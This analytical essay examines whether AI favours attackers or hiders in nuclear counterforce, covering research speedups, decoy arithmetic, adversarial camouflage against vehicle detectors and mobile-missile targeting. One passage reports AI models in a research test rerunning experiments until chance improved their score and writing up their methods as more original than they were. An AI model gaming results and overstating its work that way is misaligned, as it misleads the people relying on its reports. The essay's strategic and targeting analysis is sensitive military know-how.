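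How quickly each side benefits from AI therefore depends heavily on what it already has. An attacker with satellites and seabed microphones can turn better software into better detection almost at once. A defender with well-trained crews and many roads and hiding places can change how it moves and hides its forces almost as fast. A state that depends on a few submarines and one port has far fewer changes it can make quickly.

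### What AI does for research today

The best measurements come from AI companies studying their own engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the company's use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the rise may come from better delegation.

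The average hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. A weapons programme can't assume that AI will be good at the tasks where the programme needs help.

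The time an agent saves depends on its success rate and also on how long someone needs to check its results. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the engineer does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. At a 46 per cent success rate, the engineer spends an average of 2.1 hours per task, which is 1.4 times faster than working alone. At March's 23 per cent, the engineer would be only about 7 per cent faster. If checking takes two hours, the average at the 46 per cent rate rises to 3.6 hours, which is slower than working alone. Checking ordinary code may take minutes, but checking a change to the software of a nuclear command network could easily take longer than writing it.

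The most careful estimate of AI's effect on a whole research programme is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. It put the company's progress on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

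If AI makes slightly more than half of the work ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives roughly a doubling of the overall pace. AI research is close to a best case for such speedups because its experiments run on computers, so researchers can test ideas without pouring concrete or waiting for the right weather.

Even there, something other than labour sets the limit. In an earlier September report with the same main title, OpenAI predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It also named computing power as a constraint. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

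Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so ten times the labour with the same computing gives 3.5 times the progress. Amdahl's law, with AI speeding up 55 per cent of the work tenfold, would give only about twice the progress. The results differ because researchers in Tadepalli's model can make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, while under Amdahl's law every experiment must still be done. Weapons programmes lie somewhere between the two. Missile designers can replace some wind-tunnel runs with calculation, but a navy has to take a new submarine to sea to find out how quiet it is.

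*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of how good AI models' research ideas are. The research group Epoch AI gave each of two models 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

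In that test, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the methods look more useful and original than they were. An engineer who relied on such a write-up for a decoy or a submarine-hunting program would trust a method that doesn't work. Two newer models still failed to match the human method, even though their training data probably included it, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out an idea even when they knew it.

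These results come from one task and from models that their makers have since replaced, and Owen and Bye stress how fast progress has been. That makes the test poor evidence about 2030, but it is still decent evidence that invention lagged well behind routine engineering in 2026.

Measurements from the physical sciences are more limited and rely largely on scientists' own reports. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, which would let them do a 45-hour week's work about 1.2 times faster. The bottleneck then moved to physical experiments and checking results. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of those surveyed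 had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Scientists' use of AI fits this pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Academics are an imperfect guide to weapons engineers, who write fewer papers and have larger test budgets. But Amdahl's law predicts a backlog of untested ideas, and one seems likely to appear in weapons laboratories too.

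The public evidence closest to weapons design concerns single steps in a programme. Generous and colleagues cite FourCastNet, an AI weather model reportedly 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, because weather resembles the complex physics simulations behind modern weapons. If such simulations take up a tenth of a programme, even that speed-up shortens the programme by only a tenth. Their other example is the discovery of nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. Most of those compounds were computer predictions, so a designer who wants to coat a submarine in one still needs somebody to make it and test it in seawater.

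### Two clocks

Generous and colleagues draw a much more alarming conclusion from such examples. They describe a country's weapons programmes and the science open to its adversaries as two clocks that used to run together. Missiles and submarines now in development are due to serve until late in this century, so a country choosing them has to guess what science will make possible over that time. The guess used to be tolerable because science advanced at a fairly steady rate. If AI speeds up science, they argue, the country will be stuck with weapons designed for conditions that no longer hold.

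They support this with an argument about cost. If half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising long-shot idea a year for breaking a code, each idea costs roughly a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars, an approach they call "scientific strip-mining". At $300 per thousand, each attempt would cost 30 cents, so an AI attempt could be three million times less likely to succeed than a human one and still be better value.

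The argument works only if checking ideas is cheap, as they acknowledge. If an engineer must spend $10,000 confirming each idea, a thousand ideas cost $10 million to check, and the low price of generating them hardly matters. Codebreaking is an ideal case because a computer can tell at once whether a method factors a number. They also list new ways of identifying undersea vehicles, but this example is more doubtful. An attacker can cheaply check a detection method against old recordings, but can't learn whether it works on a rival's newest submarine without access to that submarine. The defender can check the same method against its own submarines.

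Generous and colleagues also guess that adversaries are already, or soon will be, using AI to generate and evaluate "tens of thousands of breakthroughs" in critical military technologies every week. "Candidates" would be a safer word, since Epoch AI's two models also wrote up their candidates confidently, and neither candidate was a breakthrough.

The long delay between design and deployment should hurt the attacker too, if the attacker needs large hardware. Suppose an attacker settles the design of an orbital interceptor in 2027, to stop the missiles of 2027, and finishes the constellation in 2038. By then the defender has had 11 years of AI-assisted work on decoys and new warheads, and the interceptors are outdated. Generous and colleagues write about American defences and don't extend the argument to attackers, but it applies to whichever side owns the slow hardware.

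Satellites do have the advantage of taking up improved designs faster than missile submarines, which serve for decades. If the owner replaces a worn-out fifth of the constellation every year, an improved design can spread through all of it in five years. The owner has to pay for constant replacement, but the satellites in orbit never fall far behind the latest design, as long as the improvement fits inside the same kind of satellite.

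The attacker's larger advantage is the data it has already collected. Faster research is most dangerous when it makes existing sensors better at finding existing platforms. A navy that has recorded the sounds of the sea for 20 years can search the recordings again whenever it has a better program. If the program finds a faint tone that gives away one class of submarine, every boat of that class now at sea probably makes the same tone. The defender can't take back the recordings or easily rebuild the boats.

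So the two-clocks argument is strong for attackers that can work in software against large platforms, but for those that need a fleet of new satellites and interceptors, it is mostly a reason for caution about their own plans.

### When both sides invest more

AI also lets both sides do far more work, which may shift the balance even if both double everything. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) develops a theory of this using contest success functions, formulas that turn the two sides' investments into a probability that the attack succeeds. One of the simplest is A / (A + D), where A is the attacker's investment and D the defender's. This formula depends only on the ratio of the investments, so the attacker wins half the time whether both sides invest 100 or 1,000.

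Garfinkel and Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. They found that when both sides invest more, the attacker gains the advantage while investment is low and the defender gains it once investment is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

A stripped-down version of the software case shows how it can happen. A program has ten flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found it and the defender hasn't, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that it has at least one usable flaw is

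1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

If both sides search so little that p is 1 per cent, the attacker has a 9 per cent chance. That chance rises to 61 per cent when p is 10 per cent and to 94 per cent when p is 50 per cent. It then falls, returning to 61 per cent when both sides find 90 per cent of the flaws and to 9 per cent when they find 99 per cent. It falls even though the two sides remain equally good at searching, because the defender has repaired nearly all the flaws.

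*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests using such effects to think about AI that essentially scales up existing capabilities. In counterforce, the flaws would be weaknesses in how a force hides or communicates. For the comparison to hold, there would have to be a limited number of flaws, both sides would have to be able to find the same ones, and the defender would have to be able to repair those it found. Command networks come closest to meeting these conditions. Submarines fit badly because finding a noisy pump takes less time than replacing it across a fleet, so the defender might repair only a small share of its flaws however well it searches.

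The defender has an advantage because an attacker seeking to disarm a rival needs a usable weakness in every part of the rival's force, while a hacker may need only one flaw. If the force has three parts with separate weaknesses, the attacker's overall chance is the chances for each part multiplied together. The 61 per cent chance falls to 23 per cent, the 94 to 84, and the 9 to less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

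Searching for mobile launchers reverses the roles in the theory. An army defending a border has to cover all of it because an invader needs only one gap, but an attacker searching for launchers has to cover everywhere they could hide, because the defender needs only one gap for a launcher to survive. Suppose that, as both sides invest, each additional launcher is matched by one more percentage point of surveillance coverage, and that the launchers hide independently. With 10 launchers and 10 per cent coverage, the chance of finding them all is one in ten billion. With 95 launchers and 95 per cent coverage, it is still below 1 per cent. It reaches 37 per cent when both numbers are 99, and 100 per cent when both are 100. Equal growth can therefore look safe to the defender until coverage is nearly complete, when the chance of finding the whole force rises sharply.

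No real surveillance system reaches 100 per cent, because cloud, tunnels and decoys leave gaps. But the example shows why a long record of failed searches is weak evidence that the next system will fail.

If interceptors stop 90 per cent of 100 warheads, ten get through. If both sides build ten times as much and the interception rate stays the same, 100 get through. Damage to cities depends on the number of warheads that arrive, so proportional growth favours the attacker. The defender would have to grow faster than the attacker to keep the damage constant.

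Counterforce therefore combines contests that respond to growth in different ways. The theory is least useful for a new way of detecting submarines, because that changes the formula, and no one could foresee the change from investment figures for the old methods.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides have adapted quickly to each other's weapons. Many of the small drones there are controlled by radio. When the enemy jams the frequency, the operators move to another one, and the jammers follow. Jamming has also disrupted weapons that rely on satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the guided artillery shell Excalibur hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. He thought a new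 weapon typically had about two weeks at its best before countermeasures appeared.

New hardware took longer. During 2024 Russian units began using drones that receive the operator's commands through a thin trailing optical fibre, which jammers cannot block. Ukraine built its own, and by 2025 both armies were flying them in large numbers. Countermeasures included nets over roads and guns that shoot the drones down. Neither side could wait for new tanks, so crews welded metal cages to the ones they had and added jammers.

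This matches the four classes fairly well. Changes of frequency and software came within weeks and cheap hardware within months, while the large platforms that survived did so because someone added cheap equipment to them. A nuclear defender could do the same, replacing a launcher's covers, radios and decoys during the 30 years the launcher may last.

However, the speed came from constant feedback, and very little of it from fast design. A unit that flies 100 drones a week will know within days if its success rate has dropped from 40 per cent to 10, and it can try a new antenna the next morning. It can also collect enemy wreckage and take it apart. Better AI would help with the antenna, but the test results come from daily combat, which nuclear forces don't have.

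Small attack drones can also be useful even when most of them fail. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's did not reach their targets. The drones were still among the most effective weapons of the war, because they were cheap and another was always ready. A disarming nuclear strike would be a catastrophe for the state that launched it even if it missed far fewer than 60 per cent of its targets, so an attacker can't start with a poor version and improve it in use.

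The defender also loses feedback on whether its hiding methods work. In Ukraine, a crew whose hiding place no longer works usually finds out when a drone arrives. But a state that has learned to track a rival's submarines in peacetime will only follow them, so their crews will come home and report nothing unusual.

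## Deception and decoys: whether AI helps the hider more than the finder

A defender that can't tell whether a rival has found its forces can still try to make the rival doubt what it has found. Edward Geist thinks AI will help with this kind of deception more than with the search for forces. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) makes the argument briefly, and Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* applies it to nuclear forces. In their terms, the defender in counterforce is the "hider" and the attacker is the "finder".

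### Geist's argument

A hider can photograph its own launchers from every angle, measure their heat and radar signatures, and record their radio traffic. It also knows which vehicles are real. The finder has to work from incomplete data, some of which the hider may have faked. Lin explains that collecting more data doesn't solve this problem, because the finder needs a theory of which reports to distrust, and the data behind that theory could be unreliable too.

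The next premise is that AI can design the fakes. Geist and Blumenthal's example is the generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to tell them from real examples, and each learns from the other's results. The technique became known for making photographs of people who don't exist, but a hider could train the same kind of program on the radar reflections or radio traffic of its own launchers. Newer image generators work differently, but a hider can still test a fake against a detector and change it until it passes. Geist and Blumenthal also suggest adding the telltale flaws of a fake to genuine radio traffic, so that a finder who screens out fakes throws away real signals.

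The last premise concerns information fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors into one picture. To follow several vehicles, a finder must match each dot in one image to the dot for the same vehicle in the next. Standard methods quickly find the best match between two images, even though ten vehicles can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. With three or more images, the general problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method always finds the exact best answer quickly. Working systems therefore use shortcuts that depend on assumptions about how vehicles move and how often sensors err, and a hider who guesses those assumptions can arrange for them to be wrong.

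This last premise is weaker than it sounds. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, illustrate the difficulty with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Sixty cities allow more routes than there are atoms in the known universe. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points, because good methods don't try the routes one at a time. Lin notes more generally that the theory describes the worst case, while a commander may meet only average ones, and that near-perfect answers often take far less computing. The hider's best counterargument is that it will create hard cases on purpose. A nearly correct answer may also be of little use to an attacker that needs to destroy every launcher.

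Geist and Blumenthal predict "fog of war machines", automated planners that run a deception campaign. Insight Turkey's review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* lists some of the parts: false radio signals, doctored images, objects built to fool recognition software, and bad data fed to the finder in real time. The aim is often to keep several explanations of the same evidence plausible. If a convoy could be a missile unit, a decoy unit or a road-building crew, the finder can't safely act on any one explanation.

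Geist and Blumenthal expect a "deception-dominant" world in which states can no longer tell who has the advantage. They don't conclude that AI favours the defence, because an attacker can also use deception, for instance to hide its preparations, and a decoy doesn't protect a launcher that the attacker hits anyway. They think states would be more nervous in such a world. A rival that can't tell launchers from decoys may plan for the larger number and build more weapons. Trust would also be harder to build, because each side would suspect the other of staging what it showed. American officials have voiced similar worries about AI and deception in general. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a special operations leader's warning that such deception makes a large war more likely.

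### A hundred launchers and nine hundred decoys

Suppose a defender has 100 launchers and 900 decoys. The attacker has a classifier, a program that sorts objects into types, which flags 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the decoys. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged object is real:

share real = (launchers × detection rate) / (launchers × detection rate + decoys × false-alarm rate)

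The program catches nine launchers in ten, but decoys are so much more common that half of the objects it flags, 90 / (90 + 90), are real and the other half are fake.

| Case | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | All flagged | Share real | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier (90% and 10%) | 90 | 90 | 180 | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| Better decoys (90% and 50%) | 90 | 450 | 540 | 1 in 6 | 10 |
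| Better classifier (99% and 1%) | 99 | 9 | 108 | 11 in 12 | 1 |
| Original classifier, set to flag more (99% and 41%) | 99 | 366 | 465 | 1 in 5 | 1 |

In the last case, the attacker keeps the original program but flags objects on weaker evidence. It can therefore reduce the number of missed launchers to one without better software, if it has enough weapons to hit 465 objects. The 41 per cent figure assumes that the program's scores for launchers and decoys follow bell curves of equal width.

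The outcome depends heavily on how many weapons the attacker has. Suppose it has 300, and each destroys its target. It can hit all 180 objects flagged with the original decoys and still have 120 weapons for doubtful cases. The better decoys raise the number of flagged objects to 540, and the attacker has no way to rank them, so on average it destroys 50 launchers and 50 survive.

It could buy 240 more weapons and hit everything on the list. If a weapon costs $10 million, the better decoys have added 360 targets and $3.6 billion to the price of the attack. Spread over 900 decoys, that is $4 million each, so on this measure the defender comes out ahead if it can improve a decoy for less than that. (These prices are invented.)

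A defender would want both decoys and camouflage, because they work differently. Better decoys never increase the number of launchers that the program misses, so a rich enough attacker can overcome them by shooting at more objects. But if camouflage cuts the detection rate from 90 to 60 per cent, the program misses 40 of 100 launchers instead of 10, and buying more weapons for the flagged objects would not help the attacker destroy those 40.

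Other people's trucks can serve as free decoys for launchers. If 100 launchers were hidden among a million ordinary trucks, a program that caught 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flagged only one truck in a thousand would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 trucks.

*Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) reports that coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile missile launchers during the 43 days of the 1991 Gulf War. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more, but the official air power survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one. Most of the strikes that hit something seem to have hit decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that aircrews mistook for launchers because they looked similar on the sensors. Those sensors are now very old, and they had no modern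 recognition software behind them.

### Camouflage against recognition software

Researchers have spent years designing patterns that make recognition software overlook an object. These patterns work well in simulation but much less well on real vehicles.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a two-metre printed pattern for a vehicle's roof, using only colours that their printer could produce. In simulated pictures from almost directly overhead, the pattern made one program lose the vehicle 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but only 4 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve the detail. The pattern failed completely when the camera's view was more than 60 degrees off the vertical. Over the whole test, it succeeded about 13 per cent of the time,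 compared with 8 per cent for a plain grey square of the same size.

They then photographed two die-cast model vehicles 24 times with the printed pattern on them and 24 times without it. They found no effect, but the test was too small to rule out a true success rate of up to 13 per cent.

Satellites make the problem harder for the hider. The simulation used a resolution of about 6 centimetres per pixel, while the sharpest commercial satellite images are closer to 30 centimetres. A two-metre pattern would be only about seven pixels wide in such an image. A missile launcher more than 20 metres long has room for a much larger pattern, but these experiments did not test one.

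When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 pictures of a vehicle, the detection program missed the vehicle in all 24. A single printable pattern hid it in 42 per cent of them. To match the first result in the field, a hider would have to know in advance the angle, light and background of the finder's picture.

Other recent experiments did better, but they used scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent for camouflage film on a 1:18 scale model, lower than in the simulator, whose scenes didn't match the real ones. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests on 1:24 scale cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes projecting patterns onto 3D-printed scenes in near-darkness.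 The detector's confidence stayed below 55 per cent for all nine aerial images tested. That is encouraging for the hider, but the test conditions were very different from those of a missile truck in a forest.

Tests with real vehicles have had mixed results. Shrestha and colleagues cite one team that put patterns on and near cars and reported that they worked from overhead. They also cite another that found printed patterns substantially harder to use than earlier studies had suggested.

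All these patterns attack ordinary camera images, so they would do little against radar or heat sensors. RAND concluded in an earlier study that such attacks pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies, partly because the hider has to know so much about the finder's system. RAND also said that cheaper, more ordinary techniques often work better. A tarpaulin or a net can hide a vehicle from cameras even if the hider doesn't know which program the enemy runs.

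China's military already trains for a broader kind of deception. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes exercises in what the military calls "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an opponent's software. They also practise spotting when their own machines are wrong. The exercises don't show how well these methods work, but they suggest that the hider in a future contest won't rely on a printed roof pattern.

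### Several sensors and a long watch

The attacker's most obvious response is to use more than one kind of sensor. Suppose it has a camera, a radar and a heat sensor, each as good as the original classifier, and flags an object when at least two of them identify it as a launcher. If the sensors' errors are independent, the attacker flags 97 launchers and 25 decoys, 122 objects in all, and misses three launchers. This is nearly as good as the much better classifier in the table, though no individual sensor has improved.

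The rule for combining sensors also matters. If an attacker with only a camera and a radar requires both to agree, it flags 90 objects, nine tenths of them real, but misses 19 launchers. If it accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses only one launcher but flags 270 objects. An attacker seeking a disarming strike would lean towards the second rule, so it would still need many weapons.

These gains disappear if the sensors all make the same errors. A good decoy with the right shape, metal surface and engine heat could fool all three. If the same 90 decoys fooled every sensor and the same ten launchers escaped them all, the attacker would be back to 180 flagged objects and ten misses. Using several sensors therefore mostly makes convincing decoys more expensive. An inflatable dummy may be enough to fool a camera, but matching a launcher's radar reflection, heat, weight and tyre tracks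 begins to require something close to a real truck.

Time can also help the finder, because weak clues add up. Suppose analysts pick up one clue a week about a particular vehicle, such as a visit from a fuel truck, and each clue is 1.2 times as likely to come from a launcher as from a decoy. If the odds that the vehicle is real start at 1 to 9, they rise to about 13 to 1 after 26 weeks, provided the clues are independent. Real launchers go back for maintenance, change crews and travel with guards. A decoy that has stood in the same yard for six months without any of this would be easy to rule out, even if it were painted convincingly.

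The hider can give its decoys the same routine as its launchers, but it then has to pay for crews, guards and fuel. It can also shuffle the vehicles. Unless some feature identifies the individual vehicle, a launcher and nine decoys can enter a large garage and leave in an order the attacker can't see, which returns the odds that any one of them is the launcher to 1 to 9 and makes half a year of observation useless in one evening.

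Human sources would be the hardest to fool with better decoys. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues in the CIA's journal that human intelligence still matters in the age of AI. A spy at the factory could reveal how many decoys the hider bought and how they differ from real launchers. A spy might also learn how many real launchers there are, and so how many are missing from the attacker's list.

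### The dispute over scarce images

Loss and Johnson also argued in 2019 that recognition programs would struggle to find missile launchers, because the programs learn from labelled pictures and far more of these show ordinary trucks than launchers. With 9,900 trucks and 100 launchers in the training set, a program that calls everything a truck is right 99 per cent of the time but finds no launchers. Adding artificial pictures of launchers reduces this tendency but leads the program to mistake similar trucks for launchers. Loss and Johnson stressed that a picture shows what a vehicle looks like but not what it does, and that nobody can test the program in a real disarming strike before relying on it in one.

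In *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, Kallenborn (2019) accepted these technical problems but replied that AI doesn't work alone. Drones and satellites can gather more training images. Human analysts can check what the program flags, send another sensor to look again, and narrow the search with what they know of the enemy's habits. Outsiders can't judge whether the training data is good enough, since states keep it secret.

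Kallenborn also pointed out that an attacker can choose when to strike, so it needs to know where every launcher is only on that day: "Even a peephole is a window." If the attacker has a one in a thousand chance of having located every launcher on any given day, and each day is independent, there is about a 31 per cent chance that this happens at least once in a year. But the attacker also has to recognise the day when it comes. A list of 100 located launchers looks the same whether all 100 are real or one is a decoy and the last real launcher is hidden under a bridge.

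The argument that AI will struggle to recognize missile launchers because there are too few pictures of them has weakened. Engineers can train a program to treat one missed launcher as seriously as a hundred misidentified trucks. Programs that have already learned from enormous numbers of images need far fewer examples of a new object than programs did in 2019. Russia and China also show their launchers to cameras in military parades. Both countries could still disguise them in wartime, and nobody has found a way to rehearse a disarming strike. Those two problems seem likely to last much longer than the shortage of photographs.

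In a longer paper from the same month, Loss differed somewhat from the joint article. He suggested that North Korea could fool image-recognition software by changing how its launchers look or building dummy launcher shells. But other sensors would still pick up signals, and he expected the balance to shift further towards great powers with counterforce ambitions, because they have far more money and experience. Geist's informational advantage may not much help a country that has a few dozen launchers, a small road network and an opponent that can afford to watch the whole network.

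### RAND's 2026 assessment

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a large RAND study by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues published in January 2026, supports Geist's view. It treats hiding against finding as one of four basic contests in war. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the study predicts that the fog of war may thicken even as AI processes sensor data faster than any human analyst could.

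The study describes fog-of-war machines in more practical terms than the 2019 article did. Such a system would direct cheap autonomous decoys, generate false radio traffic and time the movements of real units to fit gaps in satellite coverage. It might also reveal some real forces on purpose if that made the overall picture more confusing. Deception used to depend on a few talented amateurs, as it did before D-Day, but AI would make it a planning problem that a computer can work on continuously.

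The study's agreement with Geist is weaker evidence than it seems, because he is one of its seven authors. The study also covers warfare in general, and the nuclear case differs in ways that help both hider and finder. The hider benefits because a disarming strike must find far more than the 80 per cent of enemy vehicles that can be enough to win a conventional battle. The finder benefits because nuclear launchers are few, expensive and in service for decades, so a rival can study them throughout peacetime, whereas it has only days or weeks to study an army on the move.

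The study's claim that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have is true regardless of who wrote it. If a decoy matches a launcher in everything the finder's sensors record, each flagged object has the same one-in-ten chance of being real, and better software can't change that. To tell them apart, the finder needs a new sensor, more observation time or a spy.

### Updating without feedback

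The hider gets no feedback in peacetime, so it may keep relying on a decoy years after it stopped working. Geist and Blumenthal quote the strategist Paul Bracken on how hard it is to prove that a deception will work.

The hider can partly make up for this by trying to find its own launchers. It can buy satellite images of its own bases and train its best program on them, with every launcher and decoy correctly labelled. If that program can't tell launchers from decoys, a finder with the same images, equally good AI and no labels shouldn't be able to either. This is Geist's strongest point, and it lets the hider measure how well its decoys work instead of guessing what the enemy can detect.

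The test can still mislead the hider if the finder has a sensor the hider doesn't know about, much better AI, or a program that makes different mistakes from the hider's. Shrestha and colleagues built a pattern to fool one program, and it raised that program's failure rate by about 15 percentage points compared with an ordinary pattern of the same size. It raised the failure rate of a closely related program by about three points. A hider that tests its camouflage against only one program could easily be overconfident.

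The finder can usually update faster than the hider once it has learned something. Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue that military advantage comes from collecting data, building models from it and deploying them. A finder can do the last two mostly in software, while the hider may have to rebuild or repaint a thousand vehicles. When a launcher fires a test missile, the finder learns that the vehicle is real and can trace its past movements in old images. The places it visited then become clues to other real launchers.

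But the finder doesn't get reliable feedback either, because nobody tells it which of last year's identifications were wrong. Retraining a program on its own past judgements can make an old mistake permanent. If analysts have labelled one type of decoy "launcher" for five years, the new program will confidently identify that decoy as a launcher too. A hider who learned of the mistake would have good reason to leave those decoys unchanged.

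The hider's safest policy is probably to change most of its decoys on an irregular schedule, without waiting for evidence that they have failed. If the finder needs about six months to learn to recognise a new type and the hider replaces it after four, the type is gone before the finder can recognise it. This requires cheap decoys and a factory that can keep making new ones, and faster AI design should help with both.

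The launchers themselves are much harder to change. Russia's Topol-M missile weighs about 47 tonnes and is about 22 metres long, so any vehicle that carries it has to be very large and strong, and will probably stay in service for decades. A finder that learns to recognise the vehicle's length, its axles or the way it sinks into soft ground can ignore changes of paint. A decoy has to copy those features as well to be of much use.

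## Mobile missiles: movement and cover against surveillance

A launcher that is too large to disguise can still drive away. To destroy it, an attacker has to detect it, identify it as a launcher, track it through traffic and bad weather, and land a weapon nearby before it has gone far. The launcher survives if any of these steps fails.

AI speeds up identification the most. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. He thought AI might shrink the area an attacker must search and bomb by orders of magnitude. AI can also help with tracking by predicting where a launcher is heading and choosing which sensor to point there next. It helps less with detection, because a suitable satellite still has to be overhead, and it can't shorten the flight time of existing missiles.

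### How far a launcher can get

At 60 km/h a launcher covers 10 km in ten minutes. If it could have gone in any direction, it is somewhere inside a circle with a radius of 10 km, which has an area of 314 square kilometres:

search area = π × (speed × time)²

Doubling either the speed or the time quadruples the area to 1,257 square kilometres. These are upper limits, since roads bend and a heavy truck can't go everywhere inside the circle.

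The area where a launcher could be depends on how far it can drive between its last sighting and the weapon's arrival. Suppose analysts need 30 minutes to find a launcher in a new image, the attacking missile then flies for 14 minutes, and the launcher drives at 40 km/h. The launcher can get 29 km away, so the area is about 2,700 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks to 314 square kilometres. Eliminating that last minute would only reduce it to 274, because the missile still takes 14 minutes to arrive.

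Faster analysis also threatens a launcher that has stopped to fire. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) describes a Chinese exercise in which a crew took 27 minutes to prepare to launch. An attacker that needs 44 minutes between taking an image and striking would be too late, but one that needs 15 could destroy the missile before it launches.

### Twenty launchers on Chinese roads

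Li, who worked at Tsinghua University, calculated how many American warheads it would take to destroy China's DF-31s, intercontinental missiles that travel by road. Li assumed that the attacker knows where all 20 launchers are when it fires, and that the launchers keep moving during the 14 minutes a submarine's missiles take to arrive. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys any launcher within 2.875 km, so it can cover 5.75 km of road.

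China then had an average of 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometre. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere on about 46 km of road when the attacker's warheads arrived, so the attacker would need eight warheads to cover that road. If the roads were so dense that the attacker had to cover the whole circle within the launcher's reach, it would need 16.

| Launcher's speed | Warheads per launcher, average roads | Warheads per launcher, dense roads | Warheads for 20 launchers |
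|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 | 40 to 80 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 | 160 to 320 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 | 800 to 1,600 |

The United States had 1,632 warheads of this type on its submarines, enough for even the last case. Li concluded that driving around would not save 20 launchers once an attacker had located them, and that they had to avoid detection.

A larger force changes this result. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 North Korean launchers for shorter-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. At eight warheads per launcher, destroying 200 launchers would take 1,600, and an attacker that couldn't tell which ones had nuclear warheads would have to target them all. An attacker using conventional weapons can't blanket an area, so it has to follow each launcher until the weapon hits.

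### Radar satellites and how to evade them

Satellite cameras alone can't follow launchers. The cameras have enough daylight and clear sky for only about 30 per cent of hours over land, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Using weather data for 2021, they found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases would all have been visible at once for only 64 hours that year. Radar works at night and through cloud. Aircraft carrying radar can't fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and air defences threaten them in war, so the debate is mainly about radar satellites.

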